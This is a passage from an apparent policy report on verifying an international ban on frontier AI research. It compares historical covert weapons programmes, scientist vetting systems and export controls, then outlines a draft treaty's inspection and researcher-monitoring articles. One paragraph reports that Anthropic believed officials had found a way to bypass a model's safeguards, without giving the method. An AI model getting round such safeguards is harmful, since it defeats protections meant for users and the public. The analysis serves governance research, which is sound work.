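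These experiments resemble AI research more closely than Iraq's factories do because they were small and took place at an established institute whose lawful research used the same techniques. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience* surveyed the published papers and found a long-running effort to separate isotopes (atoms of one element with different masses), mostly for industry and medicine. The institute's researchers knew how to separate isotopes of ytterbium, a metal with medical uses, and the survey quotes a remark that they could therefore have enriched uranium. Outsiders could learn from the papers what the institute was able to do, but not whether it had enriched uranium.

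The IAEA learned more by asking questions. An enquiry based on open sources led South Korea to disclose, on 21 October 2004, another experiment in which researchers had tested a chemical method of enrichment (IAEA 2004). They had finished it 23 years earlier, in 1981. A similar enquiry about AI might start from a paper on a lawful training method and end with a request to see the laboratory's code. South Korea answered because it had accepted a duty to do so, and a government running a covert project would be less open.

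### Biopreparat and its defectors

The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded the banned work after signing it in April 1972. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and production plants, plus five military sites. They worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two ministries and Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that Biopreparat had more than 40,000 workers, including 9,000 scientists, of whom 1,000 to 2,000 were experts on deadly pathogens.

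The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* notes that the civilian network that hid military research also did some civilian research. Outsiders also had trouble interpreting physical evidence. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed about the cause until some of them could investigate in Sverdlovsk in the 1990s.

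The West learned the programme's true size from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, according to lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2013). The Federation says he showed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992 and added detail.

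With the PRISM leak rate, Grimes's model gives about a 92 percent chance that 40,000 people who all knew a secret would have exposed it within 17 years. But many of the programme's workers probably knew little about the purpose of their work. Those who did know had good reasons to stay silent, because the programme gave them secure jobs and the state punished disclosure so severely that they could speak safely only after leaving the country.

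Pasechnik's account took time to reach the public. Raymond Zilinskas writes that a British newspaper first named Pasechnik in 1994, and that many people outside the security services learned of the programme only then. In the meantime, the work had continued for a time under the new Russian government. A monitoring regime that depended on intelligence services might have the same problem, because they often prefer protecting a source to publishing what the source has told them.

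Among the weapons programmes, Biopreparat is probably the best model for a covert state AI project. Like Biopreparat, such a project could hide within a large civilian field and use equipment with lawful uses. It might need only a few hundred people, and would then have far fewer potential defectors than Biopreparat had. But if it needed a large computing cluster, that would be easier to find than a biological laboratory.

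### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

The collapse of the Soviet Union left thousands of weapons experts poor or out of work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, more than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left, many of them for Western laboratories. Western governments worried that others would go to Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which began work in Moscow in 1994 and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. By its own count, it supported more than 70,000 scientists and engineers across the former Soviet Union. Russia withdrew in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

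The headcount overstates what the centre could know or control. Many recipients worked on its projects part-time and kept their jobs at weapons institutes, where the programme did not monitor their work. In 2001, the GAO, which audits programmes for the US Congress, found that American officials did not know how many senior weapons scientists the centre had failed to reach, or where they were. In 2007, the GAO found that more than half of the scientists on the projects it reviewed in a similar US Department of Energy programme claimed no weapons experience.

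Evidence on what the grants achieved is somewhat better. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About 20 percent said they would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea, and scientists with Western grants were less willing to. The grants may have made them less willing, but scientists who were already less willing may also have been more likely to get grants. Their survey answers are also an uncertain guide to what they would do if offered such a job.

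A similar scheme for AI researchers would have fewer people to support, since the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, but it would have to offer each person far more money. A modest grant made a big difference to a Russian physicist in 1994, but it would mean little to someone who had recently been earning millions of dollars. The scheme might still be useful to monitors, because the centre's grants gave foreigners a regular excuse to visit institutes once closed to them and talk to the staff.

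### Forbidding people to publish ideas

The broadest American power to control scientific ideas comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act allowed the government to regulate "restricted data", which Wellerstein (2012) calls a new and sweeping category in *A tale of openness and secrecy*. The category covers information on how to design nuclear weapons and produce their materials, unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the law classifies it as soon as it exists, even if the person who thought of it has never seen a government document.

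Scientists had already shown why officials might want such a power. Wellerstein describes in Physics Today how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to work out the technical details of the atomic bomb in the autumn of 1945. They had spent the war working on radar and had no legal duty to keep the bomb project's secrets. They meant their manuscript as a statement that scientific secrecy was futile, and it became an early test of how far the government could restrict people who had learned nothing from the bomb project.

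The main court test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, used interviews and unclassified sources to write an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. Officials saw the article before publication because drafts had gone out for checking, and they asked a federal court to block it. American courts are very reluctant to ban publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to do so for the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But Judge Robert Warren granted the order in March 1979, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine might contribute to nuclear war.

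The order lasted about six months. That September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ever decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

A government that wanted to forbid the publication of AI methods could therefore cite one trial judge's order, which failed in practice. The scope of a ban would also be harder to defend than it was for hydrogen bomb designs, which few businesses need to discuss. Many businesses use machine learning, and a rule broad enough to catch every dangerous method would cover a lot of their ordinary work. A court might accept a narrower rule if the government could show that a particular method was very dangerous. But the government might then have to explain in court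 what the method did, and Morland's lawyers showed that a defence team could find much of an official secret in public libraries.

### How the government lost control of cryptography

Cryptography is the closest precedent for restrictions on AI algorithms, because anyone with the right training and a computer could do the research. Until the 1970s, governments did most of this research. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. Academics and companies soon took an interest.

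The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, easily detected this cryptography research because the researchers published it, but the agency had little power to stop them. In 1977, an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society to warn that publishing such papers might violate arms-export rules. In 1978, the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, then lifted the orders after protests.

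The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, tried negotiating instead. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily show their papers to the NSA before publishing. Some researchers took part, but they could ignore the agency's advice. After the NSA asked Xerox not to publish Ralph Merkle's paper on new ciphers, the programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it on the internet in 1989.

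Breit had asked for much the same thing in 1940 and got it within weeks. The authors he asked knew him or his friends, and they had a common enemy. Many cryptographers in the 1980s thought publication made people safer and suspected that the NSA mainly wanted to keep its own job easy. AI researchers are divided about the danger of their work, so they would probably receive a voluntary scheme better than the cryptographers did, but not as well as the authors Breit asked.

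Export controls were stronger because they had the force of law. Until late 1996, the United States treated encryption software as a munition, and companies could readily export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible values. In 1995, a French researcher found the key to an encrypted message in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The 128-bit keys that companies could sell to Americans had 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, far too many to search this way.

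Software was hard to keep inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann's PGP, a free program for encrypting email, spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The government allowed Philip Karn to export a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers but refused permission for a disk with the same code. Karn sued, and a court sided with the government in 1996.

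Two other plaintiffs did better. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rule that he needed a licence to publish his encryption program. A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

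These rulings would make it harder to ban the publication of AI code in the United States. But courts can allow restrictions on protected speech if the government has a strong enough reason, and no judge has ruled on code that the government claims could help cause human extinction. Other countries' constitutions may give publishers less protection.

Commercial demand probably did more than the courts to end the controls. In the 1970s, few companies needed strong encryption. By the mid-1990s, banks and online shops did, and American software firms complained that they could not sell products that their foreign competitors could. The government moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in late 1996 and relaxed most of the remaining restrictions in 2000. By then, the controls were hurting large, law-abiding companies with lobbyists and mainly benefited an intelligence agency that could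 not discuss those benefits in public.

The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, but they also left security flaws behind. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weak keys, which attackers could exploit. AI companies have more money at stake than software firms did in the 1990s, so they would have an even stronger interest in weakening a ban. But cryptography is a better guide to controlling small experiments than to controlling large training runs. A programmer could write and use a strong cipher on a home computer, whereas someone who downloads a better training method still needs the chips to benefit from it.

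### Comparing the cases

The table compares the hidden programmes with the invention of public-key cryptography by mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, between 1970 and 1974.

| Case | People | Physical traces | What gave it away | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fission research from 1940 | a small field at first | few at first | missing papers, alongside spies' reports | about 22 months |
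| Iraq's nuclear programme | 27,000 | large factories | defeat in war, inspectors and defectors | about 10 years |
| South Korea's enrichment experiment of 1979–81 | a small group | laboratory scale | open sources and a direct question | 23 years |
| Soviet biological weapons | over 40,000 | many, but similar to civilian work | defectors | 17 years |
| GCHQ's public-key cryptography | a handful | almost none | the agency's own announcement in 1997 | 23 to 27 years |

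Physical traces helped less than one might expect. Iraq had the most conspicuous buildings, but foreign analysts misjudged what was inside them. Scher thinks AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes because it leaves fewer physical traces. Even a cluster large enough to train a frontier model might be no more conspicuous than Iraq's factories.

A large workforce gives monitors more chances to find an insider who will talk, but the defectors from Iraq and Biopreparat spoke late, and Iraq's only after a war. Pasechnik needed a foreign trip to defect. Many AI researchers might find it easier to leave, because they have friends abroad and skills that any rich country would want. Some also believe that superintelligence could kill them and their families, which would be an unusually strong reason to inform on a secret project, though a state would presumably try to recruit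 people who did not believe this.

Commercial demand weakened the controls on encryption, but it also kept the research in public view, because companies want customers and academics want credit. A successful ban would remove that demand and much of the visibility with it.

### The programmes nobody found

The table can include only programmes that somebody found or that a government chose to reveal. GCHQ's work is known because the agency revealed it. If it had not, historians would not know that a small team there had hidden a major discovery for decades.

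According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, might have stayed secret if the United States had not set up a long-range detection system just in time. The Soviet Union announced the test only after President Truman had done so. American officials had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before its first test in 1953. In both cases, they learned that the programme had succeeded only after the test, which would be too late for a regime meant to prevent superintelligence.

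Known cases can make covert programmes seem easier to detect than they are. Suppose that many programmes all started 20 years ago, and that monitors discover each one at a constant rate of 3 percent a year. They would have found about 45 percent of the programmes by now, after an average of nine years each. Someone who studied only those would conclude that programmes stay secret for about nine years, but the true average for all of them would be 33 years.

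The bias is probably worst for small projects, which have fewer insiders and leave fewer traces. The known cases show that a state can hide tens of thousands of weapons workers, since two states did so for at least a decade. But they are weak evidence of how often a few dozen researchers with a modest cluster would escape notice, because the most successful examples would be missing from the record.

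## Systems that vet or track scientists today

Governments publish figures on the scientists they vet openly, though nobody knows how many covert programmes have escaped notice. The United States requires government approval for everyone who works with certain dangerous microbes. AI conferences screen papers for ethical problems, and the American and Chinese governments have recently restricted AI staff because of their nationality or jobs. Some of these systems handle thousands of people or papers a year, which is roughly what a ban on frontier AI research might require. But they mostly check facts about people and places, and a ban would also require someone to judge the research itself.

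### Approving people to handle dangerous microbes

The Federal Select Agent Program covers American laboratories that hold listed microbes or toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. Congress laid its foundations in 1996, after someone obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and greatly expanded it after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulates agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) regulates those that threaten animals and crops.

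The US Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 lists 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people approved to handle dangerous pathogens and toxins. The program carried out 196 inspections that year. The leading AI companies employ an estimated 5,000 technical staff, fewer than the program already covers, so a government could keep a list of them and visit their workplaces.

To register, an organisation names the agents, rooms and people involved and describes its planned work. Inspectors visit before it receives a certificate, which lasts no more than three years. The FBI checks each person's records, and a person's approval also expires after three years. Nobody may send a listed agent to another laboratory without permission, and the program approved 231 such transfers in 2024. A national database records who holds each agent and where it is kept.

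This oversight is fairly cheap. In a 2017 audit, the GAO found that inspecting a simple laboratory might take one or two inspectors a day, while a large one could take up to ten inspectors a couple of weeks. In fiscal year 2016, the two agencies had budgets of about $21 million and $5.5 million to oversee 276 registered laboratories, or roughly $96,000 per laboratory. At that rate, overseeing the roughly 2,600 research groups estimated from NeurIPS papers would cost about $250 million a year. That is less than the €410 million estimate based on the cost of chemical weapons inspections, and a large government could afford either.

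The program can work on this scale because it regulates a fixed list of agents at known sites. The list had 66 agents in March 2017. A laboratory test can usually show whether a sample contains one of them, and a scientist can't do the experiments without the agent. More than three-quarters of the registered organisations have approval for laboratories at the second-highest level of containment, which are expensive to build and easy to recognise. But no laboratory test can show whether an AI training method belongs on a list of restricted research, and the person using it may need only a few chips.

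### Samples nobody knew about

Regulators did not know at first how many laboratories they would have to regulate. The Scientist's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported that some laboratory safety experts had expected the tougher rules to cover 200 to 250 laboratories, but the committee that drafted the rules counted 1,653 that held listed agents or toxins. Their estimate was too low by a factor of about seven, even though the agents were physical objects and most of their owners had no reason to hide them.

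One registration can cover several laboratories, so today's 230 registrations are not directly comparable with that count. But the number of registered organisations has mostly fallen since 2015, and 105 withdrew over the following decade. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Registration may encourage organisations to give up material they had no particular reason to keep, and a rule on computer clusters could have the same useful effect.

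The system still missed some samples. APHIS's *Biennial Review and Republication of the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) cites at least 100 reports since 2003 from organisations that found agents they were not registered to hold. Many of the samples came from studies by people who had since left. Others were labelled with obsolete names, or sat in laboratories that had stopped using them decades before the rules existed. The reports cover only samples that someone found and disclosed. Old code and training data would be harder to account for, since people can copy them without removing the original.

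Changing the list is slow. The law requires a review every two years, but in March 2020 APHIS asked for comments on removing seven agents, and it didn't publish a proposal until January 2024. A revised list took effect in January 2025. At the lowest rate Barnett cites, better methods would cut the computation needed for a fixed level of AI capability about 200-fold over the same period. Officials could presumably add a dangerous item faster than they remove a harmless one, but a list of restricted AI research would still need a much quicker procedure.

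### What the vetting looks for

The FBI's check is an electronic search for anything that legally disqualifies a person. In 2024 it found 18 people who were barred from access, compared with 4,210 approvals and renewals. In the preceding nine years, the annual number barred ranged from 10 to 30. Of the 18, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had a disqualifying mental health ruling. Four appealed, all unsuccessfully.

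None of the 18 lost access because officials had discovered a plan to misuse a microbe. Searching for convictions avoids most of the base-rate problem that makes polygraphs so unreliable, because it relies on recorded facts rather than guesses about intentions. But it can therefore miss a dangerous person with a clean record. The FBI concluded in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove the case. If the FBI was right, an established anthrax researcher carried out the attacks and kept his job for years afterwards.

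Inspections also concentrate on what is easy to check. APHIS officials told the GAO that it is much easier to see whether a laboratory has locks on its doors than whether its staff carry out procedures safely. Inspectors spent a lot of time counting vials and checking records, even confirming that "Rob" in one document was "Robert" in another. Experts the GAO consulted thought the counting did little to prevent theft, since microbes reproduce and a correct count doesn't prove that nobody has taken any. The program received no reports of theft from 2003, when reporting began, to 2017, and none in 2024, which may mean that security is good, though the counts alone can't confirm this.

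The worst known failures involved safety. In 2015, a Defense Department laboratory was found to have mistakenly sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories. Some of the GAO's experts thought the program had paid too little attention to whether laboratory procedures worked, which may have contributed to such accidents. The program replied that laboratories were responsible for validating their own procedures. An AI inspectorate could easily end up in a similar position, checking staff lists and chip serial numbers very thoroughly while knowing little about the experiments.

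One part of the program does regulate the content of research. Even a registered laboratory needs specific approval for three kinds of "restricted experiment", such as giving certain microbes resistance to drugs that doctors need to control them. In 2024 the program received two requests that met the definition, and it approved both. The small number suggests governments can restrict specific experiments without slowing a whole field, at least when scientists can tell which experiments the rule covers. One of the three definitions depends on a toxin's lethal dose, but there is no comparable measure of how much a new training method would advance dangerous AI.

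Laboratories must also report changes to their work. Of the 960 amendments that the program reviewed and approved in 2024, 794 added, changed or removed a description of what a scientist was trying to do. At the same rate, about three and a half per organisation, 2,600 AI research groups would file about 9,000 such amendments a year, which a few dozen technical staff could read. But AI researchers can change direction within days, without ordering materials or equipping a new room, so they would probably either file many more amendments or write descriptions too vague to be useful.

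The program is also not fully independent, because both agencies that run it own registered laboratories. They agreed that the CDC would lead inspections of Department of Agriculture laboratories, but APHIS later led at least three of them, and officials told the GAO that they had overlooked the agreement. AI inspectors would face a harder version of this problem if their own government ran a secret project, because they would have to report on people more powerful than themselves.

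Their budget would also depend on politicians. In the autumn of 2025, Congress failed to fund the two departments for 43 days, and the Federal Select Agent Program operated with limited staff. It later reported that it had issued 164 final inspection reports that year, 19 of them late because of the lapse. A delay of a few weeks is usually tolerable for microbes in a locked freezer, but an AI developer could finish an unapproved training run in that time.

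### Ethics review at AI conferences

AI conferences already examine the content of research, but they do so to uphold ethical standards and cannot stop the work. At NeurIPS, a large AI conference, submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, which made it hard to find enough reviewers, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

At NeurIPS, reviewers can flag a paper by ticking a box, and ethics specialists then look at it. The conference reported that reviewers flagged 474 papers in 2022 (4.37 percent of submissions) and 502 in 2023 (3.77 percent). At the 2023 rate, they would have flagged about 810 papers in 2025.

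NeurIPS's account of its 2021 process lists the concerns reviewers raised and the number of ethics reviewers with relevant expertise. Some reviewers had expertise in more than one area.

| Concern | Ethics reviewers with expertise | Papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 92 | 34 |
| Poor evaluation of data or algorithms | 43 | 22 |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 47 | 52 |
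| Legal compliance | 13 | 28 |
| Privacy and security | 34 | 51 |
| Responsible research practice | 45 | 30 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 24 | 47 |

None of these categories covers whether a paper would make frontier AI more capable. A reviewer might raise that concern under "inappropriate applications and impact", but most authors at an AI conference are trying to make AI work better, and reviewers reward them for it. The reviewers' expertise also matched the problems poorly. There were three times as many reviewers with expertise in bias as papers flagged for it, but fewer than half as many with legal expertise as papers flagged for legal problems.

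A flag has mild consequences. NeurIPS (2026) does not publicly identify flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors decide whether to publish the ethics review. In some past cases, organisers gave authors guidance and citations and invited them to revise and resubmit. This is reasonable when someone forgot to document consent, but for restricted research the review would come far too late, because the authors would already have done the experiments and could post the paper online without the conference's permission.

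Reading the papers would not take an enormous staff. If an expert spent four hours on every 2025 submission, the work would take about 86,000 hours, or 49 people working full time for a year. Getting experts to reach the same verdict would be harder. In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23 percent of them. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Inspectors enforcing a clear ban might disagree less, because they would not have to choose among many decent papers. But the most difficult decisions would concern early work whose importance nobody yet understood, and experts would probably disagree a lot about it.

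### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department treated scientists much more harshly from 2018 to 2022. Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft carried out for the Chinese state. The initiative combined traditional spying cases with investigations of university researchers. Prosecutors accused many of these researchers of hiding Chinese jobs or funding from American grant agencies.

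The department never published a full list of the cases. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review compiled 77 of them from court records and press releases. They involved 148 people, 130 of whom (88 percent) were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the 77 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted or pleaded guilty. That fraction understates the department's success in court, because some cases were still open and other defendants were in China, where American police could not arrest them.

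Several of the cases against academics collapsed. FBI agents watched Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, for nearly two years. They found no spying, but prosecutors charged him with concealing a Chinese affiliation from NASA. The jury deadlocked, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, after learning that the Energy Department had not required him to disclose the affiliations in question. Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was convicted on four counts in 2022, but a judge threw out three of them and an appeals court overturned the last in 2024.

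In July 2021, the US Justice Department dropped charges against five Chinese researchers whom it had accused of hiding military ties on their visa applications. FBI analysts had questioned whether the question on the form was clear. Vague questions cause the same problem in polygraph screening. In all these cases, investigators had documents to work from and still misjudged whether someone had broken a rule about affiliations, which is much simpler than a rule about which algorithms are dangerous.

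The government had a serious case for the initiative. Some of the espionage was real. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, was sentenced to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, was convicted of lying to investigators about his paid work for a Chinese university and of related tax offences. In early 2022, FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal American information or technology. A programme aimed at one country's espionage would also probably charge many people with ties to that country, so the 88 percent figure does not by itself prove bias.

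Critics replied that the department was treating poor paperwork as spying, and that its search for Chinese connections put a whole ethnic group under suspicion. Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the initiative in February 2022 after a review of several months. He said he had found no sign that bias had driven the prosecutions, but acknowledged that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. The department continued to prosecute spying under a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and other states.

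### How scientists reacted

Two surveys suggest that the initiative frightened many people nobody had accused. Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona, working with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, surveyed almost 2,000 scientists at American research universities in 2021. About half of the scientists of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with about 12 percent of the others. Including other scientists makes the survey more informative than one of Chinese American scientists alone, although scientists with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply.

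Yu Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, analysed a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent from late 2021 and early 2022. Seventy-two percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had won federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them. Yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, ran the survey, so worried people may be overrepresented.

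The same paper used publication records to identify scientists of Chinese descent from their names, and counted one as leaving when the address on their papers changed from an American institution to a foreign one. It counted 900 departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from about half to two-thirds. Departures had been increasing before 2018 but rose faster afterwards. The pandemic, better-paid jobs in China and the growing number of Chinese scientists in America could also have contributed, so the increase cannot all be attributed to the initiative. The pattern may be different in AI, since most of the researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang tracked stayed in the United States.

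Repeating this would be unfair, and it would also make a monitoring regime less effective. The regime would depend on researchers to answer questions honestly and report suspicious projects, and people who fear prosecution over a mistake will say as little as possible. Scientists who avoid federal grants also stop sending the government descriptions of their work. Those who emigrate to a country outside the agreement are even harder to monitor, and they take their skills with them. A regime could reduce the fear by explaining the rules in advance and letting people correct honest mistakes without penalty. Similarly, the Select Agent Program lets organisations with serious problems agree to a plan to fix them instead of losing their registration.

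### China's controls on travel

The Chinese government is trying to keep its AI specialists in the country. For years it has restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. Earlier in 2026 it extended the restrictions to leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need Beijing's approval to go abroad, even for short trips.

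The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to a request for comment. The sources did not know whether the rule applied to the families of everyone on the list. They said officials had already notified several people and planned to add others over time, but no total is public.

Separate rules on exit bans, which stop a person from leaving the country at all, took effect on 15 September. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes the rules as sweeping restrictions on Chinese citizens. Officials can ban people from leaving if they consider them a danger to the country's industrial or technological security. Bloomberg reports that criminal investigations are also grounds for a ban. A leading AI engineer could therefore need permission for each trip and, in some circumstances,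 lose the right to travel abroad altogether.

The travel approvals are good evidence that a determined state can identify important AI staff at private companies and control part of their lives. Officials can ask Alibaba who its senior engineers are, and border guards can check names against a list, without understanding anyone's research. The government already had a system for controlling nuclear scientists and apparently needed only months to extend it to the private AI industry.

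If China joined a ban on frontier AI research, the same lists would help it find the people it needed to monitor at home, but they would be less helpful to its foreign partners. Defectors did much to expose Iraq's nuclear programme and Biopreparat, but an engineer who knew about a covert AI project would be much less likely to defect if the government could keep her spouse and children in China.

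Governments could negotiate around some of this. An agreement might guarantee that researchers can attend certain meetings abroad, or let foreign inspectors interview them in China without officials present. But Beijing adopted its controls to stop know-how from reaching the United States, so it would be reluctant to let American inspectors question the same engineers about their work.

The system also has a drawback for China. Bloomberg suggests that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. Some promising engineers might leave before they are important enough to be listed. The government would then have good control over today's leaders but less over the next generation.

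### The American order on foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers but left its other models running, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

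National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order, and calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Export controls can apply inside the country because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, wherever the two people are. Earlier controls on cryptography mostly tried to stop software from crossing the border, whereas this order could bar foreign employees from using technology that colleagues in the same office can use.

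The government did not publicly explain its reasons at the time. Anthropic said officials had cited national security without giving details, and it believed they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which turned up a few minor software vulnerabilities that it said other public models could also find. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, reported that the company complied but objected that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, and the Commerce Department had not responded to CNN's request for comment.

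On 1 July, Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department had lifted the short-lived controls and that Anthropic was restoring access. The company had still not learned why they were imposed.

The order took effect quickly because Anthropic ran both models on servers it controlled and could switch them off for everyone. It couldn't have done that with a model people had already downloaded. Sorting customers by nationality was much harder. According to the National Law Review article, other companies build such models into their own products and internal tools, where a foreign employee may use one indirectly or a program may send requests automatically. An order aimed at some users therefore cut off all of them, including many American businesses.

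An employer can identify foreign staff more easily than foreign customers because it already has the staff's immigration papers. But nationality is a poor guide to who might do dangerous work. Frontier developers rely heavily on foreign researchers, and excluding them would remove many law-abiding people from a project while leaving disloyal Americans in place. It could also push skilled researchers towards other countries. One of Gold's sources said that officials had discussed using an earlier executive order to bar foreign nationals from working on such models, but that the idea never made it into a draft.

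China used travel approvals, and the US used its order, to stop a rival from gaining technology or know-how, so officials could choose people by their jobs or passports. Under a research ban, officials would also need to know what those people did at work. Travel officials would know that an engineer on the Chinese list had stayed in China, but not whether she had spent the year improving a shopping assistant or working on a covert project.

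## Proposed systems for verifying a ban on AI research

To learn what an engineer had been doing, foreign inspectors would need to question her, read her employer's code and sometimes enter a building her government had not declared. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give them some of these powers. Article VIII covers which research is banned, Article IX covers checks on researchers, and Article X covers intelligence, informants and inspections of suspected sites.

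### Who defines restricted research

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would do the daily work. The body's Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would decide which research is restricted and which is merely controlled. Researchers could ask the division about doubtful cases.

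The division would start from the four categories of research that Article VIII covers: better ways to train general-purpose systems, ways to train them outside monitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. More efficient chips need less electricity for the same work, so a data centre full of them would be easier to conceal. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

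Member countries would also have to stop people from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing restricted research. Scher and colleagues included so many activities because the work can cross borders. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments would have a duty to stop the work.

If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the boundaries of the ban immediately, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. American officials took nearly five years to revise their list of dangerous microbes, so this would be an improvement, but it could also make a researcher's lawful project a crime overnight.

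### Checks on researchers

In each member country, a domestic agency would get to know the people and organisations working close to the restricted areas, explain the rules to them, and punish violations. It would also run a secure system for reporting restricted discoveries made by accident. The draft does not promise immunity to people who report their own accidental discoveries, and they would have more reason to come forward if it did.

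Because rival governments would not trust each other's agencies, Article IX suggests three international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to do restricted research or who now work in neighbouring areas, track where those researchers are employed, and place resident auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI developers. The text lists these only as measures the checks "could include", so governments would still have a lot to negotiate. A different version of Article IX, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also track researchers' whereabouts.

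The draft agreement lets a researcher's home government oversee her interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect her from a foreign official who tried to bully or recruit her, but she could hardly expose a secret state project with one of her government's officials in the room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends neutral settings and guarantees of safety instead. Such interviews would be much more informative, but a government with something to hide would be much less likely to allow them.

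### Informants and challenge inspections

Under Article X, the technical body would mainly collect information that national intelligence services chose to share. It would have no spies of its own, because Scher and colleagues think governments already have strong reasons to watch each other. The United States and China would also each check compliance independently.

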